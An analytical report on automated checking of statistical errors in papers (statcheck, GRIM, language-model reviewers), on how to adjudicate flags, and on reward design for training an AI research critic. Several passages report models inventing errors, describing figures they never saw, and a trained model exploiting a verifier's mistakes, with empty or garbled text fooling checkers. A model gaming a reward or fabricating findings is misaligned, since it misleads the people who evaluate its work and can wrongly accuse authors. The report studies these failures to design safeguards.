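Only 20 of the script's 117 flags, or 17%, were among the 61 means that Brown and Heathers had marked as inconsistent.

The model had trouble connecting a mean with a sample size or rating scale described elsewhere in the article. It also often treated continuous measurements as whole numbers, which Pleunes considers the main cause of the false flags. He had tried to make the script detect scores that average several questions, but dropped the feature because it didn't work. Brown warned him in an email that GRIM would produce many false positives without this feature.

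In 16 articles, Brown and Heathers had found testable means but marked none as inconsistent. The script flagged 58 means in these articles, 50 of them in just four articles. One wrong decision about a scale can presumably affect every mean that uses it.

Wrong sample sizes also hid errors. In one article, the script found five of the 12 marked means but passed the other seven because the model had matched them with the wrong number of people. Across all articles, the script missed 41 marked means, 22 of them in tables.

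Asking for a reason did not prevent these mistakes. The prompt even included an instruction not to mention a Likert scale, a common type of rating scale, unless the word "Likert" or "scale" appeared in the text. A model can still write a reason in the required form even when GRIM can't test the mean.

### Newer tools

The best-known newer tool is Metacheck. It was formerly called Papercheck and has a separate module for each aspect of a paper's quality (*A Modular Approach to Research Quality*, 2025). It combines text search, R code and optional queries to a language model, and uses statcheck as one component (Scienceverse, *Check Research Outputs for Best Practices*, 2026).

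An example from Scienceverse (2025) shows how a language model could help find sample sizes. The software searches the method section for numbers, retrieves the whole section to avoid cutting it into arbitrary segments, and prompts a model for the number of participants. The model returns the total and the numbers of men and women in a fixed format that code can read, such as 71, 32 and 39. But GRIM requires the number of people used to calculate a particular mean, which can be smaller than the total.

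*Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (2026) describes a program that uses fixed rules instead of a language model to check results in tables. Pleunes's statcheck script was not tested on tables, and his GRIM script often couldn't read them. The program can convert asterisks into p-values and check them, even if the table has no note explaining what the asterisks mean. It can also treat t-values as z-values, which assumes the sample is large enough. Both options let the program check more results, but each adds an assumption that could cause a false flag.

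Better extraction doesn't identify which study in a paper a flagged result comes from. *Statistical Errors in Primary Studies*, a blog post about using statcheck in meta-analyses, notes that researchers must read the paper by hand to find out. The post suggests Metacheck as a possible remedy for some of statcheck's other limitations, such as missed results.

*Package 'metacheck'* (DeBruine, Mesquida and colleagues, 2026), Metacheck's manual, describes a function for measuring a module's accuracy, so users could test such claims. No published study appears to have repeated Pleunes's experiment with a 2026 model. His results are therefore weak evidence of what current models can do, especially since he used a small model for statcheck and short segments for both tests.

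Related work suggests that stronger models will help. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) used language models to assess whether published findings can be recovered from the original data. They conclude that the models can support systematic audits but can't replace expert judgement.

### Models that invent faults

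A model that reads the context can also find problems that aren't there. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the full text of articles from eight journals of the publisher MDPI. The prompt asked whether each article contained any "clear errors" in its research methods, and told the models to leave out anything they were unsure about. The models still claimed clear errors in most articles:

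| Model | Articles with a usable answer | Share said to contain clear errors | Range across journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33,879 | 99% | 97% to nearly 100% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33,921 | 89% | 58% to 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 25,916 | 80% | 58% to 86% |

The share of articles found to have clear errors depended more on the model than on the journal. In *Humanities*, for example, Gemma found clear errors in 97% of articles and the other two models in 58%.

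Thelwall looked at some of the claims in a sample of 30 articles. Some were wrong, and others were correct but trivial, such as a missing decimal point. Only two seemed plausible and potentially serious, and he couldn't be sure about either. This was an informal check at the end of a study about retractions, so it doesn't give a reliable error rate. But an answer that a model gives for 99% of articles can hardly help separate good articles from bad ones.

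The prompt also instructed the models to quote the passage that contained the error, but they still reported errors almost everywhere.

Models can be just as unreliable at finding real errors. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning manuscripts and had two models review them. Every planted error contradicted something else in the manuscript, so a careful reader could have found it. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when the prompt also told them to cross-check the numbers and figures. When given only the text, one model noticed about 1% of the contradictory numbers and the other 36%.

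The studies used different models and papers, but their instructions may explain part of the difference in results. A model tends to report errors when asked to find them, but may not look for them when asked for a review. The wording of a prompt will probably also affect whether a model finds an innocent explanation for a flag.

### Models that accept any excuse

None of these studies measured how often a model wrongly excuses a real statcheck or GRIM error, but some indirect evidence suggests it could happen. In *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, Zhang and Abernethy (2025) had models look for errors in papers that had been withdrawn by their authors. Two models then judged whether the reported problems matched the authors' explanations. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes filled gaps with assumptions. In one case, the authors had described an error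 in equation 13, and the reviewing model had criticised an equation without a number. The judge decided this was "extremely likely" to be equation 13.

The instruction to answer "No" unless certain affected Gemini much less than o3, the other judge. Gemini accepted 55% of o3's criticisms of the papers as valid, while o3 itself accepted 37%. Without correct answers for comparison, this gap shows only that the judges had different standards. But a judge that fills in a missing equation number could also assume that a p-value must have been corrected.

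Alharbi reports that when models saw only a paper's text, half of their reviews described figures the models had never received. A model that makes up the contents of a figure might also make up a note about excluded participants.

Not all models are lenient. *Agreement Between Large Language Models, Human Reviewers, and Authors* (2026) compared how people and models judged whether rheumatology papers followed a reporting checklist. It reports that junior reviewers were more willing to accept the authors' statements, while the models applied stricter standards, probably because they relied on literal wording. Such strictness would keep a model from wrongly excusing some flags, but it could also make the model reject a one-tailed test that the authors described in other words.

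Models also have difficulty noticing that something is missing. He, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, found that models could not reliably detect omissions or methodological flaws in reports of clinical trials. The best models' agreement with experts was only fair, with a kappa of about 0.28, where 0 is agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When a model checks a flag, the right answer may be that the paper never mentions a correction.

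### Cite the passage, then recompute

An explanation should therefore count only if it passes two tests. First, the model must quote the passage that supports the explanation, and a program must find those words in the paper. Second, ordinary code must repeat the calculation with the information from that passage, and the reported value must fit the new result. If either test fails, the flag stays open but isn't yet a confirmed error, because the model may have overlooked the right passage.

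*AutoSynthesis* (2026), a system for automated meta-analysis, already uses something like the first test. It instructs a model to accept an extracted number only if it appears in the paper's results, tables or figure captions, exactly or within rounding, and to exclude numbers that describe other studies. The second test is necessary because a genuine quotation may still not explain the mismatch.

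One of the ten Huynh-Feldt flags in Pleunes's sample illustrates how this works. A 2004 psychology article reports F(9, 504) = 2.25, p = .036. Without a correction, the p-value is between .0177 and .0182, so the script flagged it. The appendix blames a Huynh-Feldt correction but doesn't give ε. If the model found a sentence that stated ε, the code could multiply both degrees of freedom by it and recompute the p-value:

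| ε in the quoted passage | Degrees of freedom | p-value | Does it explain .036? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 9 and 504 | .018 | No |
| 0.85 | 7.65 and 428.4 | .025 | No |
| 0.69 | 6.21 and 347.8 | .036 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 4.5 and 252 | .057 | No |

A stated ε of 0.69 would clear the flag, but one of 0.85 would not, even though the authors did apply a correction, because the correct p-value would then be .025.

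If the article mentions the correction but never gives ε, the second test is much weaker. With these degrees of freedom, ε can be as low as 1/9, so the corrected p-value could be anywhere from .018 to .139. The reported .036 is in that range, but so are 121 other three-decimal p-values. If the article gave an ε of 0.69, only .036 and .037 would fit. Mentioning the correction without ε therefore makes the innocent explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it.

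Other results from the same article can help show whether a correction explains a flag. Six of its seven Huynh-Feldt flags imply an ε between about 0.54 and 0.73, but the seventh, F(9, 513) = 3.11, p = .023, would need an ε of about 0.37. If its ε were in the same range as the others, its p-value would be between .004 and .010. ε can differ between analyses, so this doesn't prove an error, but it is the result to check first. A model that excused all seven flags because the article mentions a correction would miss this difference.

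An explanation for a GRIM flag has to rest mainly on the quotation from the paper, because assuming a scale with several questions makes most false means possible. Recomputing a mean with three questions per person is worthwhile only if the paper says that the scale had three questions and that the authors averaged them.

Explaining away some flags takes more than one assumption. In another article, the script extracted two χ² tests with 59 and 60 degrees of freedom, and Pleunes counted both flags as correct. The test statistics were 3.13 and 6.69, with reported p-values of "p < .04" and "p < .01", but both recomputed p-values were 1.00. The numbers 59 and 60 look like sample sizes in place of degrees of freedom. With one degree of freedom, the second result has a p-value of .0097, consistent with the reported value. The first has a p-value of .077, which is consistent only if the authors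 also halved it for a directional prediction. The model would need to quote a separate passage to support that second assumption.

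## What must be checked before a flag counts as a flaw?

Checking a flag takes much longer than raising one. In 2016, a researcher in Tilburg, the Netherlands, ran the program statcheck on a large part of the psychology literature and posted its reports online before anyone had checked them.

### The PubPeer reports

According to the German Psychological Society's *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016), statcheck scanned 50,000 psychology articles starting at the end of August that year, and the results appeared on PubPeer. Schmidt's *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* reproduces one of the reports. The report lists the flagged results with their reported and recomputed p-values, labels them "potentially incorrect", and ends with a note that they "require manual inspection".

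That note is the best defence of the project, because it means no flag was presented as a definite error. But it left readers to check the flags themselves. If these articles averaged as many flags as those in the large statcheck survey, there would have been about 40,000. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take one person almost four years of full-time work.

Schmidt objected that the comments were anonymous and that nobody had read the papers first. An author who had changed jobs might never receive the email about the comment. PubPeer was known for exposing forged data, so authors couldn't tell whether the comment was a friendly reminder about typing errors or an accusation of misconduct. Schmidt also describes researchers on Twitter who read too much into a clean report, boasting of a "health certificate" because their studies had passed.

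The Society criticised the project and, according to Schmidt, demanded the deletion of all incorrect entries. Statcheck's developers replied on 25 October 2016 with *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016), which defends the program as a way to promote accurate reporting. Two days later, the researcher who had posted the reports sent a separate letter with the same title. It concedes that statcheck sometimes makes mistakes, "as any program or human does", and announces a rescan of the same articles with version 1.2.2 instead of 1.0.1.

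Newer versions of statcheck can fix bugs, but someone still has to check each flag against the paper. In the 2017 validity study, which used version 1.2.2, 11 of the 26 false flags still came from Huynh-Feldt corrections. In May 2017, Schmidt wrote that even demonstrably wrong comments on PubPeer remained uncorrected. The only systematic inspection he mentions was by an anonymous user who went from post to post pointing out statcheck's mistakes.

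### Flags during peer review

Journals can use the same program with less risk. If an editor sends the flags to the authors before publication, they can correct a typo or explain a one-tailed test, and a false alarm takes them a few minutes to resolve instead of leading to a public comment. The authors also have the data, which outside readers usually lack. The publisher PsychOpen uses statcheck in this way.

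Nuijten and Wicherts (2024), in *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline*, tested whether the practice reduces errors. They compared two psychology journals that had added statcheck to their peer review, *Psychological Science* and the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with two that had not, the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* and the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. The sample covered more than 7,000 articles with more than 147,000 test results. After the change, inconsistencies and decision errors both fell considerably more steeply in the journals that used statcheck than in the other two.

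Nuijten and Wicherts call this preliminary support. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that the journals themselves decided whether to adopt the program. Editors who care enough about errors to adopt it may also introduce other reforms, and two journals in each group are too few to separate the effects of those reforms from the effect of the program.

The study also measured inconsistencies, which an author can remove in several ways. Fixing a wrong number improves the paper, and so does printing the corrected degrees of freedom beside a corrected p-value, although in that case the original result was sound. Rewriting the result in a format that statcheck can't read would also remove the flag, but would leave any error in place. A drop in flags therefore doesn't show how many errors authors fixed.

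Groß tried statcheck on a smaller scale with the committee that selected papers for a 2019 security workshop. Nine of the submissions contained statistical tests. One of these had invalid statistics, and two used the wrong method for their experimental design. Statcheck had flagged two of these three papers, but the committee members found the serious errors themselves. The program's output may have been useful as a reason to look more closely.

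### Five steps

Adjudication can follow a fixed order, starting with the cheapest checks:

| Step | False alarms it removes | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the program's input with the published page | Lost symbols, misread tests, numbers from the wrong place | Whether the printed numbers are right |
| Look for evidence against the check's assumptions | Checks that don't apply, such as GRIM on a continuous measure | Cases where the paper says nothing |
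| Recompute under each explanation that the paper supports | One-tailed tests, corrections, composite scores and missing answers that the paper describes | Which number is wrong if no explanation fits |
| Ask the authors for data or an explanation | Correct values that look wrong because the paper left something out | Cases where nobody answers or nobody can verify the answer |
| Grade the severity | None, but it separates slips from material flaws | How much a borderline error matters |

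Misreadings affect language models as well as statcheck. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for mistakes in machine-learning papers. One paper correctly stated that an error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. The conversion to text dropped the root sign, and the checker flagged the resulting 1/n as a mistake. Anyone can clear that flag in seconds by looking at the original page.

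Software can do some of this work too. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called Skepthical in which two models from different companies independently extract numbers from a paper. For each number, they must quote at least eight consecutive words from the passage that contains it. The program keeps only the numbers both models agree on. Another model then receives the quoted passage, but not the extracted number, and extracts the number again. If the result matches, ordinary code checks the arithmetic.

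The second step is to ask whether the check applies. In one of Bianchi's false alarms, the paper precisely defined the letter Z as a list of probabilities, but the checker reported that it wasn't one, probably because other papers use the letter for something else. For a statcheck flag, this step means reading the paper for one-tailed tests and corrections, as Groß did.

A possible explanation for a flag must also produce the reported number. The PubPeer report on one of Schmidt's papers lists F(1, 7) = 3.74, p = .035, but statcheck recomputed the p-value as .094. The paper used Huynh-Feldt corrections, but they can't explain this difference. The 1 in the degrees of freedom means that the test compared two conditions, so the correction factor ε can't be lower than 1/(2 − 1) = 1, and the correction changes nothing. A one-tailed test would give .047, which doesn't match either. At least one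 of the printed numbers must therefore be wrong.

Recomputing can't show which number is wrong, but the author may know. Schmidt confirmed four errors in this paper. One was a p-value in a different result, reported as .002 instead of .004. The others were a wrong F value and two wrong sets of degrees of freedom. By his account, then, the mistake that Statcheck had reported as a decision error was a slip in the F value or the degrees of freedom, and the p-value of .035 was right.

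An author's explanation must also fit the reported numbers, but authors often don't provide enough information to tell whether it does. Brown and Heathers requested data for 21 articles, and 12 of these remained unresolved. A missing reply doesn't prove an error, because authors may have lost their files or left research, or may be unable to share confidential data.

The severity grade comes last because it depends on which number was wrong and which claims rely on it.

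### When the answer is "undetermined"

Adjudicators need a fourth verdict, "undetermined", alongside benign discrepancy, slip and material flaw, because they will have to guess in some cases if they must choose between "error" and "no error". "Undetermined" applies when the available evidence fits both a sound result and a mistake, as when a paper mentions a sphericity correction without giving ε.

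An undetermined flag should come with a note of what would settle it, such as the value of ε or the number of people who answered a question. The verdict can then change if the authors reply or publish their data.

How researchers count undetermined flags can greatly change the estimated precision. Suppose an adjudicator confirms 40 of 100 flags, clears 30 and can't decide about the other 30. The true precision is between 40% and 70%. Leaving out the undetermined flags gives 40/70, or 57%, but this is accurate only if the undetermined flags contain the same share of errors as the rest. They may not, because authors who made mistakes might be less willing to send their data.

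### How three studies judged flags

Three studies give an idea of what adjudication involves in practice. Their results are difficult to compare because they judged different kinds of flags and used different standards:

| Study | What was judged | Judges | Result | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groß | 34 statcheck flags on 252 test results | A human coder | 29 confirmed (85%) | No figure in the main text |
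| Bianchi and colleagues | 316 GPT-5 flags in 60 papers | The study's authors | 263 confirmed (83%) | No figure for whether an error was real |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Flags from 12 AI reviewers on 30 papers | Language models and code | For ten of the reviewers, 1% to 23% clearly false | Correlations of .32 to .58 for general criticisms |

Groß built his list of error types from the cases he found. Mistakes by authors included typos, rounding errors, miscalculations and undisclosed one-tailed tests, while those by statcheck included misclassified tests and missed corrections. Recording the cause lets a reader who would excuse an undisclosed one-tailed test count those cases separately. Nearly 40% of the errors seemed to be serious miscalculations.

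He also looked for errors that statcheck had missed. Eight papers had results that the program couldn't read, for example because they appeared as images, so he converted these papers into readable text and ran statcheck again. His sample had only 34 flags, so even if they were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the confirmed share would run from about 69% to 95%.

Bianchi and colleagues used one GPT-5 model to find possible mistakes and a second to remove false alarms. They then randomly selected 60 papers and divided them among themselves to check the remaining flags. Of the 316 flags, 53 were false. They attribute most of these to unusual notation or errors in text conversion.

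The 83% may not apply to machine-learning papers in general. The researchers drew the 60 papers only from those in which the checker had reported at least one potentially substantive mistake, and such papers may contain more real errors. They did look beyond the checker's reasoning. In one case, the checker objected to a step in a proof. A flawed proof can sometimes be repaired, but the human reviewer constructed a counterexample showing that the theorem itself was false.

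Zubeldia and colleagues compared 12 AI reviewers on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. They planted 357 errors in copies of the papers and also gave the reviewers unaltered copies to count false alarms. An unaltered paper may already contain mistakes, so flags on these copies needed adjudication too.

Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, judged whether each review had found the planted errors. If their verdicts differed or were uncertain, one model judged the case again with the full paper. The three models were unanimous in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions. About 35% of cases went to the second round, mostly because the verdicts were uncertain. The second round reversed 2.7% of all decisions, and 7.4% still had a low-confidence verdict afterwards.

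One of the researchers also judged the reviews of a single astrophysics paper without knowing the panel's verdicts. The researcher and the panel agreed in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the panel credited a reviewer with finding an error and the researcher did not.

This agreement is weak evidence of how well the models judge false alarms. The correlations between their votes were .90 to .93 when they looked for a planted error and had a record of exactly what it was. The correlations fell to between .32 and .58 when the models judged general criticisms of unaltered papers without such a record. Nobody compared these verdicts with a human's. Judging a statcheck or GRIM flag is more like this second task, although the arithmetic leaves less room for opinion.

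Code repeated the calculations behind numerical flags, and models that were given the cited papers judged complaints about citations. An average over all flags would hide differences between types. Among the stronger reviewers, 30% of mathematical flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning were judged false, compared with 3% of general criticisms.

The study includes "ambiguous" as a verdict, but its false-positive rate is the share of all flags that were clearly false. On the astrophysics papers, 2.8% of Skepthical's 106 flags were clearly false. The other 97.2% include ambiguous flags as well as confirmed ones, so that figure is not precision in the sense used for statcheck.

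### Mistakes that adjudicators make

The author of a flagged result often knows the most about it but also has an interest in clearing it. Schmidt admitted several errors, but one of the 14 false alarms he counted in the paper with 18 flags is doubtful. A sphericity correction could explain the other 13, but not the chi-squared result of 0.13 with one degree of freedom. The PubPeer report gives the paper's p-value for that result as .929, whereas statcheck recomputed it as .718.

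Schmidt says that statcheck misread the test, but .718 is the correct p-value for these numbers. The flag is therefore right unless statcheck misread one of the numbers. Comparing them with the published article would settle this, but on the evidence in the report, the verdict should be "undetermined".

People who build a checker have the opposite interest, because every confirmed flag makes it look better. The annotators in Bianchi's study were its own authors. Groß had no stake in statcheck's success, but one of the papers he judged was his own. To test whether such interests affect the judgments, someone with no connection to the paper or the checker could judge a sample of the same flags.

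Disinterested experts can disagree too, especially about severity. In Bianchi's study, the human reviewers classified 86 of the 263 confirmed mistakes as substantive, and the checker classified 76 that way. Both classified 62 of the same mistakes as substantive. Their agreement had a kappa of about 0.66, which is well above chance but far from perfect. The researchers also disagreed among themselves about which mistakes were substantive, and they advise caution about the exact numbers.

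Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three models each give the wrong verdict 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong in

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

or about 10% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time, and the unanimous votes make the verdicts look more reliable than they are. Models that have all learned from similar papers might, for instance, share the belief that Z can't stand for a list of probabilities.

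Zubeldia and colleagues tested for one kind of shared error and found that judges didn't favour reviews written by models from their own company. On average, a judge from the same company as the reviewing model credited reviews with 1.4 percentage points fewer detections than the other judges did in astrophysics, and 0.2 points fewer in machine learning. But the researchers point out that this test can't detect a preference that all three judges share. It also covered only the search for planted errors, not the judgement of false alarms.

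The choice of judges still affected the results. Skepthical's detection rate in astrophysics was 70.6%, 9.3 points ahead of the best single model. Without the Google judge, and with ties counted as misses, the rate fell to 63.3% and the lead to 2.6 points.

Two other parts of the procedure were not fully independent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that decided unclear cases, had already voted on them as a panel member, so it is less surprising that it rarely reversed a verdict. Skepthical's mathematics module judged the mathematical flags, including those Skepthical had raised. If the module made an error about an equation while writing the review, it could repeat the error when judging the flag.

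Even a hand-coded reference set contains errors. Pleunes removed 51 results from the hand-coded statcheck set and found five others that the coders had left out although they met the inclusion rules. One of the 51 was a t value of 1.7059, which the coders had converted from an F value of 2.91. The conversion is mathematically valid, but the t value doesn't appear in the article. Such errors mainly affect estimates of how many results a program can find, and have less effect on estimates of how often its flags are right.

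Pleunes's recheck seems to contain a mistake too. One article reports χ²(1, N = 72) = 20.06 for two different findings in a row. In the first, 55 of 72 participants chose a Black candidate over a White one. In the second, 84% chose the candidate with the better grades when that candidate was Black, but only 32% did when that candidate was White. Pleunes thought it highly unlikely that both tests would give the same value, suspected a reporting error, and excluded the repeated result as a duplicate.

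The numbers in the article are enough to check this. The percentages and the total of 55 fit only one division of the participants, in which 32 of 38 people chose the better-qualified Black candidate and 11 of 34 chose the better-qualified White candidate. The two tests then give

(55 − 17)² / 72 = 20.06

and

72 × (32 × 23 − 6 × 11)² / (38 × 34 × 43 × 29) = 20.06.

Both reported values are correct. They match because the two groups were almost the same size, so both tests measure nearly the same thing, the participants' overall preference for the Black candidate.

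## Is it better to reward raw flags or adjudicated ones?

Adjudicated flags are the better reward if the research critic has to tell real errors from benign discrepancies. Adjudication takes human time, but only for flagged results, and statcheck flags fewer than one in ten of the results it reads. Raw flags take almost no human time, so a developer can collect them from many more papers. The extra volume may make up for the false alarms, depending on whether those alarms are random.

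### What more data can fix

Suppose the reward's errors are random and depend only on whether the critic's claim is right. The average gap between the rewards for right and wrong claims then shrinks from 1 to J, the Youden index. Random scatter in an average falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so a smaller gap takes disproportionately more examples to detect:

examples needed with noise ≈ examples needed without noise / J².

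With a J of 0.8, the factor is 1/0.64, or about 1.6, so roughly 1,600 noisy labels are as informative as 1,000 clean ones. The factor is 4 for a J of 0.5 and about 11 for a J of 0.3. The rule is approximate, and works best when about half of the critic's claims are right and the two error rates are similar. The backward correction that Cai and colleagues tested doesn't remove the need for extra labels, because it multiplies the variance by 1/J².

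By this rule, raw flags seem to be better value. With the J of 0.96 from the validity study, training would need only about 9% more examples, and running statcheck on a few more papers is much cheaper than paying people to check flags.

But statcheck flags the same correct results every time, so its false alarms aren't random. Ten times as many papers like those in the validity study would contain about 340 real errors and 260 false alarms, and each would still earn a reward of 1. More examples therefore can't reveal a difference in reward between the two.

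Mixing in a few adjudicated labels helps only a little. If someone adjudicates a random fifth of the flags and the developer rewards the rest without checking them, a false alarm still earns 0.8 on average, compared with 1 for a real error. Leaving the unadjudicated flags out of training would teach the critic this distinction better. The critic would see only a fifth as many flags, but the difference in reward between a real error and a false alarm would be 1 instead of 0.2.

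### The cost for 1,000 papers

According to counts reproduced by Pleunes, statcheck read 685 results in the validity study's 48 articles and flagged 60 (8.8%). Adjudicating those 60 correctly would remove all 26 known false alarms without anyone having to check the other 625 results.

The table scales these counts up to 1,000 papers. It allows ten minutes of a person's time per item, which is a guess. The last row uses Schmidt's estimate that the 435 results statcheck couldn't read contain 22 errors.

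| What a person checks | Items | Hours | Real errors confirmed | False alarms left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (raw flags) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 542 |
| Every flag | 1,250 | 208 | 708 | 0 |
| Every result that statcheck read | 14,271 | 2,378 | 708 | 0 |
| Every result, including unread ones | 23,333 | 3,889 | about 1,167 | 0 |

Checking every flag would take one person about five weeks of full-time work. The total would be 104 hours at five minutes per flag and 625 hours at thirty. Papers with more tests also take longer to check. The articles that Nuijten and Wicherts studied had about 21 readable results each, compared with 14 in the validity study. If the same share of results were flagged, checking the flags in 1,000 of those articles would take about 307 hours.

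Some flags will take less time than others because false alarms cluster within papers. An adjudicator who finds the sentence about a sphericity correction can use it to check every flagged F test in that paper. The estimate doesn't include waiting for authors to send their data, which would take much longer.

Each flagged result needs to be adjudicated only once, because a published paper doesn't change. The verdict can be reused for thousands of reviews of the same paper, as long as the software correctly matches each of the critic's claims to a result. In mathematics, by contrast, a model writes new answers at every training step, each of which has to be checked.

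Adjudication also changes which statcheck setting is best. One-tailed detection should be off if someone will check the flags. In the validity study, turning it off added 12 flags, which would take two hours to check and include five real errors.

Checking flags takes about 18 minutes per real error found. Checking the unread results one by one would take more than three hours per error, because about 95% of them are probably sound.

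Better extraction would be a cheaper way to find some of these errors. At the rates Pleunes reports, running his script three times on each of 1,000 papers would cost about $19 and take 37 hours of computer time. Someone would then have to adjudicate the new flags.

### Second opinions in mathematics

Developers of mathematics models already combine a fast checker with a slower one. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these answers were correct. The researchers read 200 of them and disagreed with the models about only one.

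They then trained TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to give a second opinion on rejected answers. It never sees the answers that the rules accept. In a comparison on two models, adding TinyV to the rule-based checker gave these scores:

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
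| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

The averages rose by 2.6 and 2.8 points, and training took only 6% longer. But almost all of the first model's gain came from HardVerify-Math, a test that Xu and colleagues assembled from questions with hard-to-check answers. They also chose training questions on which the rules had rejected correct answers. The gain would probably be smaller on questions that the rules grade correctly. Gupta and Joshi also point out that nobody has reported how often TinyV accepts a wrong answer.

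*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used a similar hybrid, in which a general-purpose model rechecked whatever the rules rejected. The average score on six tests rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. The gap didn't close as training continued, which suggests that more training alone would not have made up for the weaker checker.

Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the second checker. On the rejected answers, its precision rose from 68% to 73%, and the share of correct answers it recovered rose from 49% to 62%. But the model trained with this checker scored only 55.6%, because it had learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. In separate tests, even empty characters or garbled text could fool checkers that write out their reasoning, while checkers that give only a verdict were more robust.

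As a precaution, a language model that adjudicates flags could see only the paper and the flag, and give its verdict before training starts, so that the critic can't persuade it with a clever review.

### Soft weights from a poor verifier

A verifier can be useful even when most of the answers it approves are wrong. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) worked with questions that had no answer key. The usual method samples many answers from the model and rewards it for agreeing with the most common one. This fails when the model makes the same mistake repeatedly.

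Liao and colleagues had a second language model turn each solution into a short computer program and compare the program's output with the solution's answer. An answer that passed counted as several votes, for example five, and any other answer counted as one. Only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed were correct, and roughly half of the correct answers failed. Even so, weighted voting beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test. For one small model, the score on a competition-level test rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Some other gains, such as a rise from 3.5% to 4.1%, were much smaller than the variation between runs.

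Discarding every answer that failed verification worked less well than giving verified answers more weight in the vote. Suppose six solutions give the right answer but fail verification because the second model writes faulty programs, while one wrong solution passes. If a passing solution counts as five votes and a failing one as one, the right answer wins six to five, but discarding the failed solutions leaves only the wrong answer.

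Soft weights would not help much if every flag had the same weight, so each weight has to reflect evidence about that flag. A developer could give a reward of 0.2 when the reported p-value fits a sphericity correction mentioned in the paper, and 0.9 when no known explanation fits. There is also less room for error because a flagged result usually has only one flag, while in Liao's experiment dozens of answers to the same question could outvote a mistake.

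### Checking what gets paid

The mathematics schemes recheck rejected answers because accepted ones are nearly always right. Huang and colleagues found that three rule-based checkers had a precision above 99%. In the validity study, by contrast, all of statcheck's mistakes on the results it could read were false alarms. Copying TinyV exactly would mean rechecking the 625 unflagged results, which contained no errors, and leaving all 26 false alarms in place.

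A research critic therefore needs the mirror image of these schemes, with a second look at claims that are about to earn a reward. Suppose a language model reviews the 60 flags, clears 80% of the false alarms and wrongly clears 10% of the real errors. These rates are invented for illustration. About 31 real errors and five false alarms would still earn the reward, so precision would rise from 57% to about 85%. Among flagged results, J would rise from zero to

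0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

The reward could then teach the critic something about which flags are real. But if the reviewing model always missed the same kind of false alarm, J would still be zero for that kind. A person would have to check some of the flags the model upheld to find out whether this was happening.

When there isn't enough time to check every flag by hand, it makes sense to concentrate on the kinds most likely to be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model trained mainly on its own majority votes, with correct labels for 20% of the problems. The labels prevented a collapse when the researchers carefully chose which problems to label, but not when they chose at random. In Zhang's study of leaky programming tests, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false rewards. For statcheck, the equivalent would be to start with papers that mention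 corrections or directional predictions. A small random sample of the other flags would still need checking to find new causes of false alarms.

### A graded reward

A simple adjudicated reward gives the critic 1 for a real error and 0 for a false alarm, so a typo counts as much as a material flaw. False accusations also carry no penalty, so if the developer adds up the rewards, the critic can still maximize its total by objecting to everything.

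The following table is one way to fix both problems. The numbers are illustrative, and saying nothing about a flag always earns 0:

| Adjudicated verdict | Critic alleges an error | Critic clears the flag | Critic asks for missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material flaw | +1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Slip | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Benign discrepancy | −1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Undetermined | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

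To clear a flag, the critic has to give the correct explanation, such as a one-tailed test or a sphericity correction. Questions earn a small reward only when the paper leaves the matter open, because otherwise the critic could collect points by asking about everything. The reward for an allegation depends on the adjudicator's grade, so exaggerating a typo earns nothing extra.

The validity study shows how this changes the incentives. Assume, generously, that all eight real decision errors were material flaws and the other 26 real errors were slips:

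| What the critic does with the 60 flags | Raw flag reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Alleges an error every time | 60 | −12.8 |
| Clears every flag | 0 | −8.0 |
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Alleges the 34 real errors and clears the rest | 34 | +18.4 |

With the graded reward, the critic earns the most by being right.

### How sure should the critic be?

The size of the penalty determines how confident the critic should be before it alleges an error. If a correct allegation pays v, a false one costs c, and p is the chance that the error is real, speaking beats silence when

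p × v − (1 − p) × c > 0, or p > c / (v + c).

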